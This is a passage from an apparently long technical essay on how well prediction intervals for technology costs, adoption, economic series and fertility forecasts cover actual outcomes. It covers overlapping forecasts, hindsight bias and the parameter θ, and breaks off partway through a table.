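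*Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1997), an earlier version of the work on density forecasts, offers one remedy. It splits a record of forecasts made h years ahead into h sub-series, each containing every h-th forecast, so that the periods within a sub-series do not overlap. The forecaster tests each sub-series at a level of 5/h percent and rejects the forecasting procedure if any fails. Diebold and colleagues call this inefficient but expect the inefficiency to matter little with the huge datasets available in finance. On the 15-year technology record, it would divide the five-year forecasts into five sub-series of one forecast each.

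Even long records can contain few non-overlapping forecasts. For economic growth, Lunsford and West had 93 forecasts per country at a horizon of ten years, 78 at 25 years and 53 at 50 years. They point out that these include at most ten, four and two non-overlapping forecasts, respectively. The coverage rate at 50 years therefore reflects about two separate outcomes, so it is less precise than a rate based on 53 independent forecasts would be.

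Pooling many series is the natural response, and it helps a great deal if their shocks are unrelated. If they are not, the series will tend to miss together. Suppose that forecasts for n series start in the same year and that the correlation between any two series' misses is ρ. The series then provide as much information about coverage as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible. With 90 percent intervals, it means that one technology's miss raises the chance that another misses from 10 to 19 percent. Yet it makes 50 technologies worth only about eight or nine independent ones, and no number of further technologies could raise the total above ten. Only forecasts covering other periods can do that.

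Some dependence between technologies is likely in Farmer and Lafond's data, because they class 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals, and several of these belong to the same production chain. For example, the dataset includes polyvinyl chloride, the vinyl chloride it is made from, and ethylene, from which vinyl chloride is commonly made. A jump in the price of ethylene could therefore raise the costs of the other two. Farmer and Lafond simulated replicas of their dataset to allow for overlapping forecasts, but they generated each technology's record separately, which would leave out shocks common to several technologies.

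Pooled counts also give long records disproportionate weight, because the number of possible forecasts grows with roughly the square of a record's length. When m is 5, a 15-year record contributes 45 forecasts, but the 79 annual costs for US milk contribute 2,701, a third of the 8,212 possible forecasts in the whole dataset. Farmer and Lafond limited the horizon to 20 years, which reduces milk's share to about a fifth. They also tried giving every technology equal weight and found no qualitative difference. However, the dataset contains far fewer than 8,212 separate outcomes.

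### Hindsight in the data and in the choice of model

A hindcast should use only what a forecaster could have known at the forecast origin. Leaving out data from after that date isn't quite enough, because statistical agencies and companies revise their figures, and the forecaster might have started from a preliminary figure that was wrong. Lunsford and West had only the latest version of each series, so, as they note, their analysis leaves out the effects of revisions.

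The effect is largest at short horizons. Suppose yearly changes have a standard deviation of 5 percent, later revisions move the latest price by a similar amount, and the drift is known. One-year intervals that cover 90 percent of outcomes in a hindcast on the revised data would have covered about 75 percent for someone using the preliminary price. Ten-year intervals would have covered about 88 percent, because the accumulated shocks are much larger than the error in the starting price.

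For many technologies, there was no preliminary series. Farmer and Lafond's chemical data come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so a hindcast from 1960 uses figures compiled more than a decade later. They also selected technologies with hindsight, starting with 66 and dropping 13 whose improvement over the full record was not statistically significant. This suits a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster halfway through a record could not have known which costs would keep falling. Leaving out technologies whose progress stalled or reversed may make the remaining trends look more dependable than they seemed at the time.

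A hindcast is also a weaker test if the model has been adjusted to match its results. Farmer and Lafond's formula includes a parameter, θ, for the tendency of good years to follow good years. Averaging estimates from individual technologies gave a θ of 0.25, but they used 0.63, the value that best matched the size of the forecast errors. The adjusted formula was therefore bound to agree with the errors to some extent. However, they fitted only one number to more than 6,000 forecasts, and it matched the errors well across nearly all of the 20 horizons. The adjustment also widened the intervals, raising the upper limit for solar in 2023 from about $0.87 to $1.00, whereas a forecaster who wanted the forecasts to look more precise would have reason to narrow them.

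Choosing among several models can be more misleading. Suppose a forecaster tests five procedures on ten independent outcomes, and each procedure has a nominal coverage of 90 percent but a true coverage of 70 percent. Each has a 15 percent chance of covering at least nine of the outcomes. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one of the five did so would be 55 percent, and the forecaster might then publish that one with an apparently excellent record. In practice, all five would be forecasting the same prices, so their results would be correlated and the chance would be between 15 and 55 percent.

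The forecaster can guard against this by choosing the model on one group of technologies and measuring its coverage on another, provided the groups share few shocks. Splitting a single record by date is harder, because a test period covering the last five years of a 15-year record contains only one complete five-year outcome. Publishing the intervals before the outcomes exist removes hindsight, but a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score.

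## Coverage measured in economic, business and population forecasting

The largest tests of prediction intervals come from fields with far more data than technology forecasting. Business forecasters can score a method on thousands of series, and some national economic records are long enough to test forecasts decades ahead. Coverage in these tests was usually below the nominal level, often by ten percentage points or more, but some intervals came close to it and a few were far too wide.

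### The M-competitions

In 1982, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues published the first M-competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 real series. They fitted each method to the earlier part of a series and checked its forecasts against the later values. The competition scored only point forecasts, but Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987) used the same series to test prediction intervals in a paper titled *Confidence intervals*, the older term for them.

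Makridakis (1995), in *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity*, reports that the share of observations outside the prediction intervals was close to the theoretical share in the data used for fitting, but much higher in later data for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. In the later data, 95 percent intervals contained 83 percent of outcomes one period ahead and 74 percent six periods ahead, which is half a year for a monthly series. If the errors were normal and the forecasts correctly centred, the intervals would have needed to be 43 percent wider at one period and 74 percent wider at six to reach 95 percent coverage.

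Standard intervals take their width from the residuals, which are the gaps between the fitted model and the past data, so they have the right width only if future errors resemble the residuals. *Sampling distributions of post-sample forecasting errors* (Makridakis and Winkler, 1989) compared the two and found differences that were "quite large and somewhat variable". The variability makes it harder to correct the intervals by multiplying them all by the same factor.

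Makridakis also reports that a model's fit to past data was only weakly related to its forecast accuracy. The correlation was about 0.2 for the first three periods ahead, so fit explained 4 percent of the variation in accuracy, and the correlation fell to zero by the twelfth period. Choosing the model with the smallest residuals therefore narrows the intervals but barely improves the forecasts.

Prediction intervals also covered too few values when the forecasting model was selected automatically. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2000), in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*, studied methods that forecast from weighted averages of past values, giving recent values the most weight. They matched each method to a statistical model, which let them choose among the methods by a formal criterion and compute prediction intervals for all of them.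 They applied the procedure to the M-competition series and to those of M3, a successor with 3,003 series. According to Hyndman's post on R-bloggers, nominal 95 percent intervals in the version published in 2002 contained between 71 and 87 percent of the values held back for testing.

The next competition, M4, scored prediction intervals as well as point forecasts. It compared 61 methods on 100,000 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M4 Competition*). Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, then applied the runner-up, FFORMA, to the series from the first competition and M3. They compared it with two standard automatic procedures, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. ARIMA is a large family of models that includes the random walk with drift.

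Nominal 95 percent intervals from the two standard procedures covered as little as 76.8 percent of outcomes. FFORMA, which combines the intervals of several methods using weights designed to give the right coverage without unnecessary width, covered 94.5 percent on average. Comparing that average with the standard procedures' worst result favors FFORMA somewhat. However, the standard procedures' coverage never exceeded 95 percent, as it sometimes should have if their errors were due only to chance.

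### Averages over ten to fifty years

Technology forecasts often cover longer horizons than the M-competitions did. The best evidence at horizons of decades comes from Lunsford and West, who used 136 annual series to test 68 percent intervals for a variable's average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. They divided the series into 92 that plausibly return to a stable average, such as the growth rates of GDP and consumer prices, and 44 that plausibly do not, such as interest rates and exchange rates.

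The table below gives median coverage for three of the six models. The first treats each year's value as an independent draw around a fixed average. In the second, an autoregressive model, part of each deviation from the average carries over to the next year. The third is a random walk without drift.

| Model | Stable series, 10 years | Stable series, 25 years | Stable series, 50 years | Wandering series, 10 years | Wandering series, 25 years | Wandering series, 50 years |
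|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 50 percent | 42 percent | 27 percent | 13 percent | 9 percent | 4 percent |
| Autoregressive | 70 percent | 66 percent | 54 percent | 55 percent | 40 percent | 31 percent |
| Random walk | 95 percent | 98 percent | 100 percent | 70 percent | 72 percent | 78 percent |

The same model's coverage could be far too low, about right or far too high, depending on the series. Treating interest rates and exchange rates as independent draws would have produced nominal 68 percent intervals that typically contained 13 percent of ten-year outcomes. Treating growth rates as random walks would have produced intervals that contained nearly every outcome, but only because they were typically 6.6 times as wide as those of the independent model at ten years and 24 times as wide at fifty.

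At ten years, coverage was close to 68 percent for both the autoregressive model on stable series and the random walk on wandering ones. Lunsford and West considered no model well calibrated at fifty years. The random walk's coverage for wandering series then had a median of 78 percent but varied widely between samples, falling below 44 percent in a quarter of them and exceeding 89 percent in another quarter.

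Even when the median coverage rate was right, coverage varied between series. For the autoregressive model's ten-year forecasts, the middle half of the coverage rates ran from 61 to 80 percent. Chance alone would produce about this much spread if every interval were correct and each series supplied ten independent outcomes, roughly the number of separate decades in each record. These results therefore don't show that the model suits some stable series better than others.

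The independent model for growth rates is equivalent to a random walk with drift. In an earlier version of the study, Lunsford and West give its error variance for average growth. Converted to the total change in the logarithm, that variance is K²(τ + τ²/m), the formula Farmer and Lafond use for technology costs.

The independent model's median coverage of 50 percent at ten years may not count against the technology formula, because the stable group includes inflation, money growth and population growth, where a high value in one year tends to be followed by another. Lunsford and West report that for GDP growth, productivity growth and equity returns, which have little of this persistence, the independent model performed about as well as the better models, whose median coverage across all the stable series was 64 to 73 percent.

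Ignoring persistence can greatly reduce an interval's coverage. The typical correlation between one year's value and the next was 0.10 for productivity growth and 0.62 for inflation. If the autoregressive model is correct and the forecaster has 48 years of data, a nominal 68 percent interval that ignores this correlation would cover about 64 percent of ten-year outcomes for productivity growth and about 41 percent for inflation.

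Lunsford and West cite 2007 work in which Clive Granger and Yongil Jeon modeled the logarithm of GDP as a random walk with drift and forecast it 10 and 15 years ahead. Realized GDP almost always fell inside the 90 percent intervals.

### Fertility rates fifteen years ahead

Population forecasters have tested intervals on the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) made fifteen-year hindcasts for 144 countries and territories from 1995, 2000 and 2006. They compared BayesTFR, the model behind the United Nations projections, with a neural network and a spline regression, which fits connected straight-line segments. All three models had overall coverage close to the nominal 80 and 95 percent.

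BayesTFR did worse in countries that started with between 1.5 and 2.1 births per woman. In these countries, coverage of its 80 percent intervals fell as the horizon lengthened, reaching about 63 percent in the last five years. Over all fifteen years, 19.6 percent of outcomes in this group lay below the interval, almost twice the intended 10 percent.

Much of this error came from central forecasts that were too high. BayesTFR includes a recovery phase that raises low fertility towards a long-term level, and on average it forecast increases for countries starting below about 1.66 births per woman. In the data, fertility tended to fall from any starting level above about 1.5. Its intervals were also narrower than those of the other two models, so they were less likely to contain the outcome when the central forecast was too high.

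In countries where fertility started at 2.1 births per woman or more, by contrast, all the models came close to nominal coverage at long horizons. The median forecasts of the three main models were still about 0.1 births too low on average, but the intervals were evidently wide enough to make up for the error.

The spline regression's coverage for countries starting below 1.5 births depended heavily on a technical choice, smoothing the coefficients across forecast years. With smoothing, its 80 percent intervals covered 79.6 percent of outcomes in years 11 to 15, compared with 61.8 percent without it. Ciganda and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing by testing the model on the decade before each forecast origin, and in those tests the smoothed version scored only 0.6 percent better than the unsmoothed one. A forecaster could easily have dismissed that difference and published intervals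 with far too little coverage for these countries.

Coverage also varied widely between countries, which the averages did not show. The neural network's 95 percent intervals contained every outcome in 57 percent of the populations but fewer than 80 percent of outcomes in 6 percent of them. If each population had supplied 45 independent outcomes, correct intervals would have contained all of them in only about 10 percent of populations. Misses clearly clustered within populations, and some clusters crossed borders. After 2006, for example, fertility fell in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea, although all three models had forecast increases.

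The study also included a simple benchmark that resembles a technology forecast, extending each country's own trend in the logarithm of fertility, estimated from the last five to ten years. Its median error was 12.6 percent, compared with 8 to 9 percent for the three main models. In the countries with the lowest fertility, most outcomes outside the benchmark's intervals were above them, as one would expect if declines had slowed or reversed after the forecast origin.

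### What carries over to technology trends

Lunsford and West got their best results by matching the model to the persistence of the series. FFORMA and the fertility network achieved good coverage by learning from many other series how wide intervals should be. Chatfield concluded from earlier studies that intervals tend to be too narrow, but less so when based on past forecast errors instead of a theoretical formula. None of these methods guarantees good coverage if the trend changes, as the fertility forecasts for East Asia show.

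The warning about persistence in yearly changes applies directly to technology costs, but the 71 to 87 percent coverage measured in the M-competitions applies less well. M3 alone has more than a thousand monthly series, and many business series have seasonal patterns that a forecaster can misjudge. Annual technology costs don't have that source of error, so there is no reason to expect their intervals to have the same coverage.

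A slowing trend can cause larger errors in forecasts of technology costs than in most economic forecasts, because few economic series change as steeply for as long. If a forecaster extends a decline of 10 percent a year and the true rate slows to 5 percent, the price after ten years will be 72 percent higher than forecast. If a decline of 1 percent a year slows to 0.5 percent, the price will be only 5 percent higher than forecast after the same period.

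Trends are harder to judge from short records. Makridakis plots the inflation-adjusted price of copper over four spans of increasing length. The price appears to fall over about two years, stay flat over 14 and rise over roughly four decades, but over the longest span, which starts in 1800, it has fallen. A 15-year technology record could mislead a forecaster in the same way.

The good results for GDP and productivity growth also come from much longer records, with at least 48 past values behind every forecast. In the random-walk formula, error in the estimated drift makes up 17 percent of the ten-year variance when the estimation window m is 48. That share rises to 40 percent when m is 15 and to 67 percent when m is 5, the window Farmer and Lafond usually used. The economic evidence therefore mainly tests how future shocks accumulate, while forecasts from short technology records depend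 much more on the estimated drift.

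## Coverage measured on technology costs and adoption

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk with drift on technology costs. They made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies at horizons of one to 20 years, basing each on the preceding five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the model predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice what it predicts, so the model's intervals were too narrow.

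### Fifty-three technologies on one scale

The technologies improved at very different speeds, with carbon black becoming about 1 percent cheaper each year and transistors almost 40 percent. Faster progress was also less steady. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to the 53 pairs of estimates and found that volatility was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year therefore typically has a volatility of about 0.10, and one whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year has a volatility of about 0.40. With 15 past changes and independent shocks, the 90 percent interval ten years ahead extends a factor of 2 either way for the slower technology and a factor of almost 18 for the faster one.

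To pool such different errors, Farmer and Lafond divided each one by K̂, the volatility estimated from the five changes before the forecast origin. If the yearly shocks are independent and normal, the square of this normalized error should average

(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m),

where m is the estimation window. With m = 5, the average should be 2.4 at one year and 60 at ten years. The fraction in front, which equals 2 here, allows for error in K̂. After five calm years K̂ is too small, so an ordinary error divided by it looks enormous. Dividing the normalized error by √(τ + τ²/m) as well gives values that should follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, whatever the technology or horizon.

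Farmer and Lafond compare distributions of errors and do not count how often outcomes fall within a particular interval, but the size of the errors can be used to approximate coverage. If the mean squared error is twice the stated value, a typical error is √2, or about 1.41, times as large as stated. A nominal 90 percent interval from a normal distribution extends 1.645 stated standard deviations on either side of the forecast. That equals only 1.16 actual standard deviations, so the interval covers about 76 percent of outcomes. The same calculation with the t distribution gives 79 percent.

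These percentages are rough because a few forecasts made after unusually calm periods can dominate the mean squared error. In theory, the square of a t variable with four degrees of freedom has infinite variance, so even an average over thousands of forecasts is unstable. Farmer and Lafond also compared the whole distribution of errors with the t distribution. A few extreme values hardly affect this test, and the uncorrected formula failed it too.

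### Widening the intervals for runs of good years

Farmer and Lafond's correction lets part of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change:

y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1},

where v_t is a new independent shock and θ is the fraction that carries over. At θ = 0.63, the value they chose, the correlation between one year's change and the next is 0.45. Runs of good or bad years take the cost further from its trend than independent shocks would, and they make a five-year average a poorer guide to the drift. They also distort K̂, because the changes within a run resemble one another. With five changes and θ = 0.63, K̂ is about 10 percent too low.

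In Lafond and colleagues' approximation for long records and horizons, the correction multiplies the error variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63 the multiplier is 1.90, which makes the intervals 38 percent wider. Its maximum is 2, at θ = 1, so Farmer and Lafond needed almost all the widening that this kind of correction can provide. If the mean squared errors had been three times as large as predicted, no value of θ would have widened the intervals enough.

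θ appears much smaller when estimated from the individual cost records. Eight of the 53 estimates were close to 1 or −1, probably because the estimation failed. The rest averaged 0.27, or 0.25 when weighted by the number of forecasts.

Annual averaging alone could produce a value this large. Many of the costs are averages over a year, and averaging a random walk creates a correlation of about 0.25 between successive changes, which corresponds to a θ of 0.27. It also smooths the changes, making K̂ about 18 percent lower than the volatility of the underlying cost. A forecaster who uses annual averages therefore needs wider intervals even if the underlying shocks are independent.

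Farmer and Lafond simulated the entire study many times to see which values of θ were compatible with the errors. Each time, they generated 53 artificial records with a chosen θ and the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, then ran the same hindcasts on them. At θ = 0, the real errors were far larger than the simulated ones. At θ = 0.25, they were slightly too large at horizons of one to six years but compatible with the simulations at longer horizons. At θ = 0.63, they fell within the range of 95 percent of the simulations at every horizon.

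Farmer and Lafond then measured the distance between the error distribution and the t distribution in three ways, using 10,000 replicas. With θ = 0.63, between 16 and 21 percent of replicas fitted worse than the real data, so the mismatch could plausibly be due to chance. With θ = 0.25, only 0.1 to 1.1 percent did. The evidence against 0.25 is weaker than it looks, because the replicas leave out shocks common to several technologies.

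### How much the match proves

Farmer and Lafond chose θ to match the errors, and the agreement across 20 horizons is weaker evidence than it seems because, beyond the first few years, the correction multiplies the variance by a nearly constant factor. If the uncorrected formula has the right shape, a θ that fits at five years will also fit at ten and twenty. The agreement mostly supports the shape, τ + τ²/m, which they did not adjust.

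The correction should widen the intervals very little at the shortest horizons. The real errors at one and two years were visibly larger than the corrected formula predicts, though still within the simulated range, and the one-year errors were at the edge of that range. Heavy-tailed shocks could be part of the reason. Farmer and Lafond found in simulations that such shocks increase errors mainly at short horizons, but they found little evidence of heavy tails in the data.

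A single θ also fits some technologies badly. Estimates from individual records had a standard deviation of 0.35. US milk, which supplies about a fifth of all the forecasts, had a θ of 0.04. Solar modules had a θ of 0.05 with a standard error of roughly 0.15, so their own record gives little support for the common value of 0.63. Farmer and Lafond thought a common θ was probably wrong for individual technologies, but justified using one by the accuracy of the resulting error estimates. θ is probably best treated as a general allowance for error.

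Farmer and Lafond made a more independent check by changing the estimation window. They chose θ with m = 5, then used it to predict the errors for windows of up to 16 changes. The errors fell as the window lengthened, roughly as predicted. If drifts had changed often, old data would have made the forecasts less accurate, so longer windows would have reduced the errors less or even increased them. However, the check uses the same technologies, and fewer than a third of them had records long enough for windows beyond 16. Only five remained at a window of 35, which is close to the 33 changes used for the solar forecast.

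Farmer and Lafond also repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time on a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew with the horizon in much the same way. A few unusual records therefore probably did not produce the result. Choosing θ on one half and measuring coverage on the other would be a stricter test of the intervals.

At long horizons, costs tended to be higher than forecast, which left the prediction intervals off centre, and widening them cannot fully fix that. Up to 11 years ahead, the bias was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that, Farmer and Lafond found evidence of bias, although from fewer forecasts and fewer technologies. They had left out technologies without significant improvement, so a forecaster who cannot select with hindsight would probably see a larger bias in the same direction.

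### Intervals that assume future production is known

Many forecasters use an experience curve, also called Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond and colleagues estimated that the cost of solar modules fell 23 percent per doubling. They tested prediction intervals based on this curve on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown.

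Their model makes each year's change in the log cost equal to ω times the change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. The exponent ω is −0.38 for solar. If production growth was steady in the past, the error variance τ years ahead is

σ²(τ + (τ²/m) · (r_f/r_p)²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks, r_p is the past yearly growth of log cumulative production and r_f is its future growth. If growth continues at the old rate, this is the random-walk formula again. If growth doubles, the part of the variance due to estimation error quadruples, because any error in ω then applies to twice as much new production.

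In the hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues supplied the experience curve with the actual later production, which no forecaster would have had. Even so, it was only slightly more accurate than the random walk with drift, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. This is because cumulative production grows so smoothly that knowing it adds little to knowing the date. For example, if production grows by 10 percent a year with a volatility of 10 percent, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 2 percentage points.

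The results therefore apply to intervals that are conditional on production, and a planner must also allow for uncertainty about production, which these intervals leave out. For example, solar's cumulative production had been growing by 0.32 a year in logs. If a forecaster assumes that this will continue for ten years and growth averages 0.20 instead, the experience curve implies a cost 58 percent higher than forecast, before any other shocks. Lafond and colleagues also note that their technologies come from published experience-curve studies, so the sample probably favors products that follow such curves.

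They allowed less for runs of good and bad years than Farmer and Lafond did. They used the average of the individual estimates, 0.19, and judged the errors compatible with the model. Fitting the value to the errors could give about 0.4, but the result changed with the estimation window and the maximum horizon. They took this as a sign that the model was incomplete or that conditions had changed. If 0.4 were correct, nominal 90 percent intervals based on 0.19 would cover about 86 percent of outcomes.

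The choice of θ affects published forecasts. For the random-walk forecast of solar prices in the same work, Lafond and colleagues used a θ of 0.23, whereas Farmer and Lafond had used 0.63. With the same volatility and record length, the smaller value makes long-range intervals about 13 percent narrower on a log scale. Two closely related tests on nearly the same data support widening the uncorrected intervals, but by amounts ranging from about 17 to 38 percent.

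### Energy costs since 2010

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied the experience-curve method to solar power, wind power, batteries and the electrolyzers that make hydrogen. For each of a series of past dates, they estimated the parameters using only earlier data, then forecast later costs using the deployment that actually occurred. They report that most later values for solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95 percent intervals.

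Finding that most later values fell inside the 95 percent intervals is weak evidence of good coverage, since 70 percent would also count as most. Forecasts from successive dates are also checked against many of the same later values, so they are not independent tests. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate, but their intervals were wide enough to allow for this because the record was short and volatile. Intervals decades ahead are very wide even with a much longer record. With rapid deployment, the 95 percent interval for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 runs from roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

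Way and colleagues also compared actual solar costs with 2,905 projections from large models of energy and the economy. On average, the projections showed the cost of solar systems falling 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, and none showed a decline of as much as 6 percent a year. Costs actually fell 15 percent a year. Even a 6 percent annual decline would have left 2020 costs 2.7 times as high as they were. The modeling teams did not intend the projections as forecasts, and the spread has no nominal coverage, but a reader who treated it as a range of likely outcomes would have been badly misled.

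*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) also found that experts' ranges performed worse than statistical ones. It compared forecasts made at various earlier dates with the 2019 costs of six technologies. These were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyzer, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The four statistical methods extrapolated costs as a function of either time or deployment.

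*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the statistical methods' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely than the experts' ranges to contain the 2019 cost, though some statistical methods did so more often than others. For 2030, too, Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the statistical methods. Social pressure may keep experts from forecasting large falls. The researcher Gambhir told Quartz in 2021 that experts risk being laughed at if they predict an 80 percent fall in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast.

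For five of the six technologies, however, the median forecasts were higher than the actual costs. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by policies and by social and market forces. Trends can steepen abruptly, as in onshore wind. Berkeley Lab estimated that the cost of onshore wind electricity fell by 35 to 46 percent per doubling over a recent five-year period, two to four times the long-term rate.

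Six technologies observed in one year are too few to establish a general bias. If the medians were correct and the technologies independent, at least five of the six costs would fall below them 11 percent of the time. The technologies are not independent, as the researchers emphasize, so such a result would be more common than that. In Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts, the errors went the other way, with costs falling more slowly than predicted. The two studies give no good reason to shift every central forecast in one direction, but they do suggest that forecasts for a whole sector can err in the same direction in the same decade.

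Some newer methods combine experts' judgment with data from past technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate the complexity of a technology's design instead of predicting its future cost. The researchers used the ratings to choose a range of plausible experience curves. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar modules, the projected cost ranges overlapped actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. This result is encouraging, but three technologies provide little evidence about coverage.

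### The 2013 solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. Its median for 2024 is $0.27 per watt in 2013 dollars. The table shows how the prediction interval depends on θ, and its last column gives each interval's true coverage if θ = 0.63 is correct.

| θ | Basis for the value | 90 percent interval for 2024 | Coverage if θ is really 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
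| 0 | Independent shocks | $0.11 to $0.70 | 78 percent |
| 0.05 | Solar's own record | $0.10 to $0.73 | 80 percent |
| 0.25 | Weighted average across technologies | $0.09 to $0.84 | 86 percent |
| 0.63 | Matched to the pooled errors | $0.08 to $0.97 | 90 percent |

To land outside the widest interval, the price would have had to drop by more than 19 percent a year for eleven years, nearly twice the historical rate, or rise by about 1.6 percent a year. Way and colleagues report a 15 percent annual fall for complete solar power systems, which is a rough benchmark for a fast decline because modules are only part of a system. At that rate, the module price would have reached 14 cents in 2024, half the median forecast but inside all four intervals.

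Scoring the forecast properly requires the same kind of price that was used to make it. Lafond and colleagues describe their solar series as average selling prices adjusted with the US GDP deflator, a broad measure of inflation. US prices rose by roughly a third between 2013 and 2024, so the lower limit of the widest interval is about 10 cents in 2024 dollars. A spot price of 9 cents would fall outside that interval, even if the market-wide average in the same year was 15 cents and fell inside it. The result also depends on the year, because shortages and gluts affect module prices. Quartz reported that solar prices rose in early 2021 after a jump in the cost of polysilicon, the raw material for most solar cells.

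Even with the right price, one outcome would be weak evidence about θ. A price of 14 cents in 2013 dollars is only about 2 percent more probable under θ = 0.63 than under θ = 0. A price of 8 cents, close to the lower limit of the widest interval, is only about twice as probable under θ = 0.63. Scoring one-year forecasts for each year from 2014 to 2024 would provide eleven outcomes, but with 33 past changes the corrected and uncorrected one-year intervals are almost identical. The share of outcomes inside those intervals could show whether the volatility was about right, but it could not test the correction for longer horizons.

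Some published ranges cannot be scored for coverage. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. They based this on earlier hindcasts of 62 technologies with fitted lines. They state that the limits of the range are not confidence limits. The range shows the typical size of an error, and if the errors are normal, such a range contains only about half of outcomes. A cost of 13 cents would therefore not have counted against the forecast the way a miss counts against a 90 percent interval.

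### Forecasting adoption

Forecasting the cost in a particular year from an experience curve requires a production forecast. Adoption is harder to extrapolate than cost because growth eventually slows as the market fills, and early data give little indication of when that will happen. Forecasters often fit an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

Zielonka and Trutnevyte (2025), in *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, tested probabilistic forecasts for eight technologies in 39 countries, including solar power, wind power, heat pumps and electric cars. They combined six S-curve formulas, three fitting methods and four lengths of history into 72 model variants. For each variant, they collected at least 450 curves that fitted the past almost as well as the best one, extended them into the future, and used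 the spread of the results as the forecast distribution.

Such a spread isn't guaranteed to have the right coverage. It shows how many different curves are compatible with past data, but it doesn't directly measure how far actual adoption departs from a fitted curve. Zielonka and Trutnevyte therefore scored every variant on hindcasts, over ten years for most technologies and five for electric vehicles. The score penalized inaccurate forecasts, wide intervals and values outside the 1st to 99th percentile range. Variants that scored better got more weight in the final forecast for each technology and country.

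No variant was best everywhere, but those based on the widely used logistic curve did worst on average. In a separate test on data from 2017 to 2022, the weighted combination was more accurate than any single variant and had more reliable intervals. Actual capacity usually fell inside the forecast's interquartile range, which should contain only half of outcomes, so the central part of the distribution may have been too wide.

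These forecasts were fairly easy in some respects. They extended at most a few years ahead, and installed capacity changes slowly because most of the equipment from one year is still there the next. The forecasters also excluded records in which capacity fell by more than 30 percent in a year or stayed unchanged for more than five years (three for electric vehicles). These exclusions removed erratic records that would have been hard to fit, but also some stalls and reversals that a planner would want an interval to cover.

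The median forecasts were close to actual capacity for wind power, but tended to be too high for biogas and too low for solar power, heat pumps, and battery and hybrid cars. Solar adoption thus grew faster than the median forecast in many countries, just as solar costs had fallen faster than in Meng and colleagues' forecasts. If faster deployment helps to reduce costs, these errors are connected, and a planner who treats them as independent when combining adoption and cost intervals could understate the chance that solar power becomes both much more common and much cheaper than expected.

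## Why fitted intervals come out too narrow

Hindcasts of technology costs, national economies and business series have all shown undercoverage, and many of the causes are the same. In his post on R-bloggers, Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty in a time-series forecast: random shocks, estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the past data will continue. Forecasters generally account for only the first. Chatfield's similar list adds that errors may not follow a normal distribution and that a model using other variables needs forecasts of those variables too.

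These sources differ greatly in size. Heavy-tailed shocks, for instance, hardly affect a 90 percent interval. If shocks follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the forecaster assumes a normal distribution with the same variance, a 90 percent interval for the next year covers 91 percent of outcomes. A 99 percent interval covers 98 percent, so it misses twice as often as stated.

### Five past changes, five years ahead

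Ignoring the error in estimated parameters makes intervals too narrow, and the effect is far larger when the record is short. Suppose a forecaster has five yearly changes in a technology's log cost, estimates a volatility of 0.10 from them, and wants a 90 percent interval for the cost five years ahead. Counting only future shocks gives a half-width of 1.645 × 0.10 × √5 = 0.37, or a factor of 1.45 either way. This interval would be correct if 0.10 were the true volatility and the average of the five changes were the true drift.

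At this horizon, the error in the estimated drift has a variance of 5K², equal to that of the five future shocks combined. It doubles the total variance and would by itself cut coverage to 76 percent. The error in the estimated volatility would by itself cut coverage to 82 percent, because making an interval too narrow lowers coverage more than making it too wide by the same amount raises it. Together, the two errors cut coverage to 69 percent.

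Coverage falls further if part of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. For the random-walk forecast, Farmer and Lafond derive an error variance of

K² · [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

At θ = 0.63, the value matched to the pooled errors, the forecast error variance is 16.3K². A forecaster who counts only future shocks allows for 5K², and coverage drops to 59 percent. Including the drift error and using the t multiplier raises coverage to 83 percent, even if the forecaster assumes independent shocks.

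The table compares these results with the same calculation for 15 past changes.

| What the 90 percent interval allows for | 5 changes, independent shocks | 5 changes, θ = 0.63 | 15 changes, independent shocks | 15 changes, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
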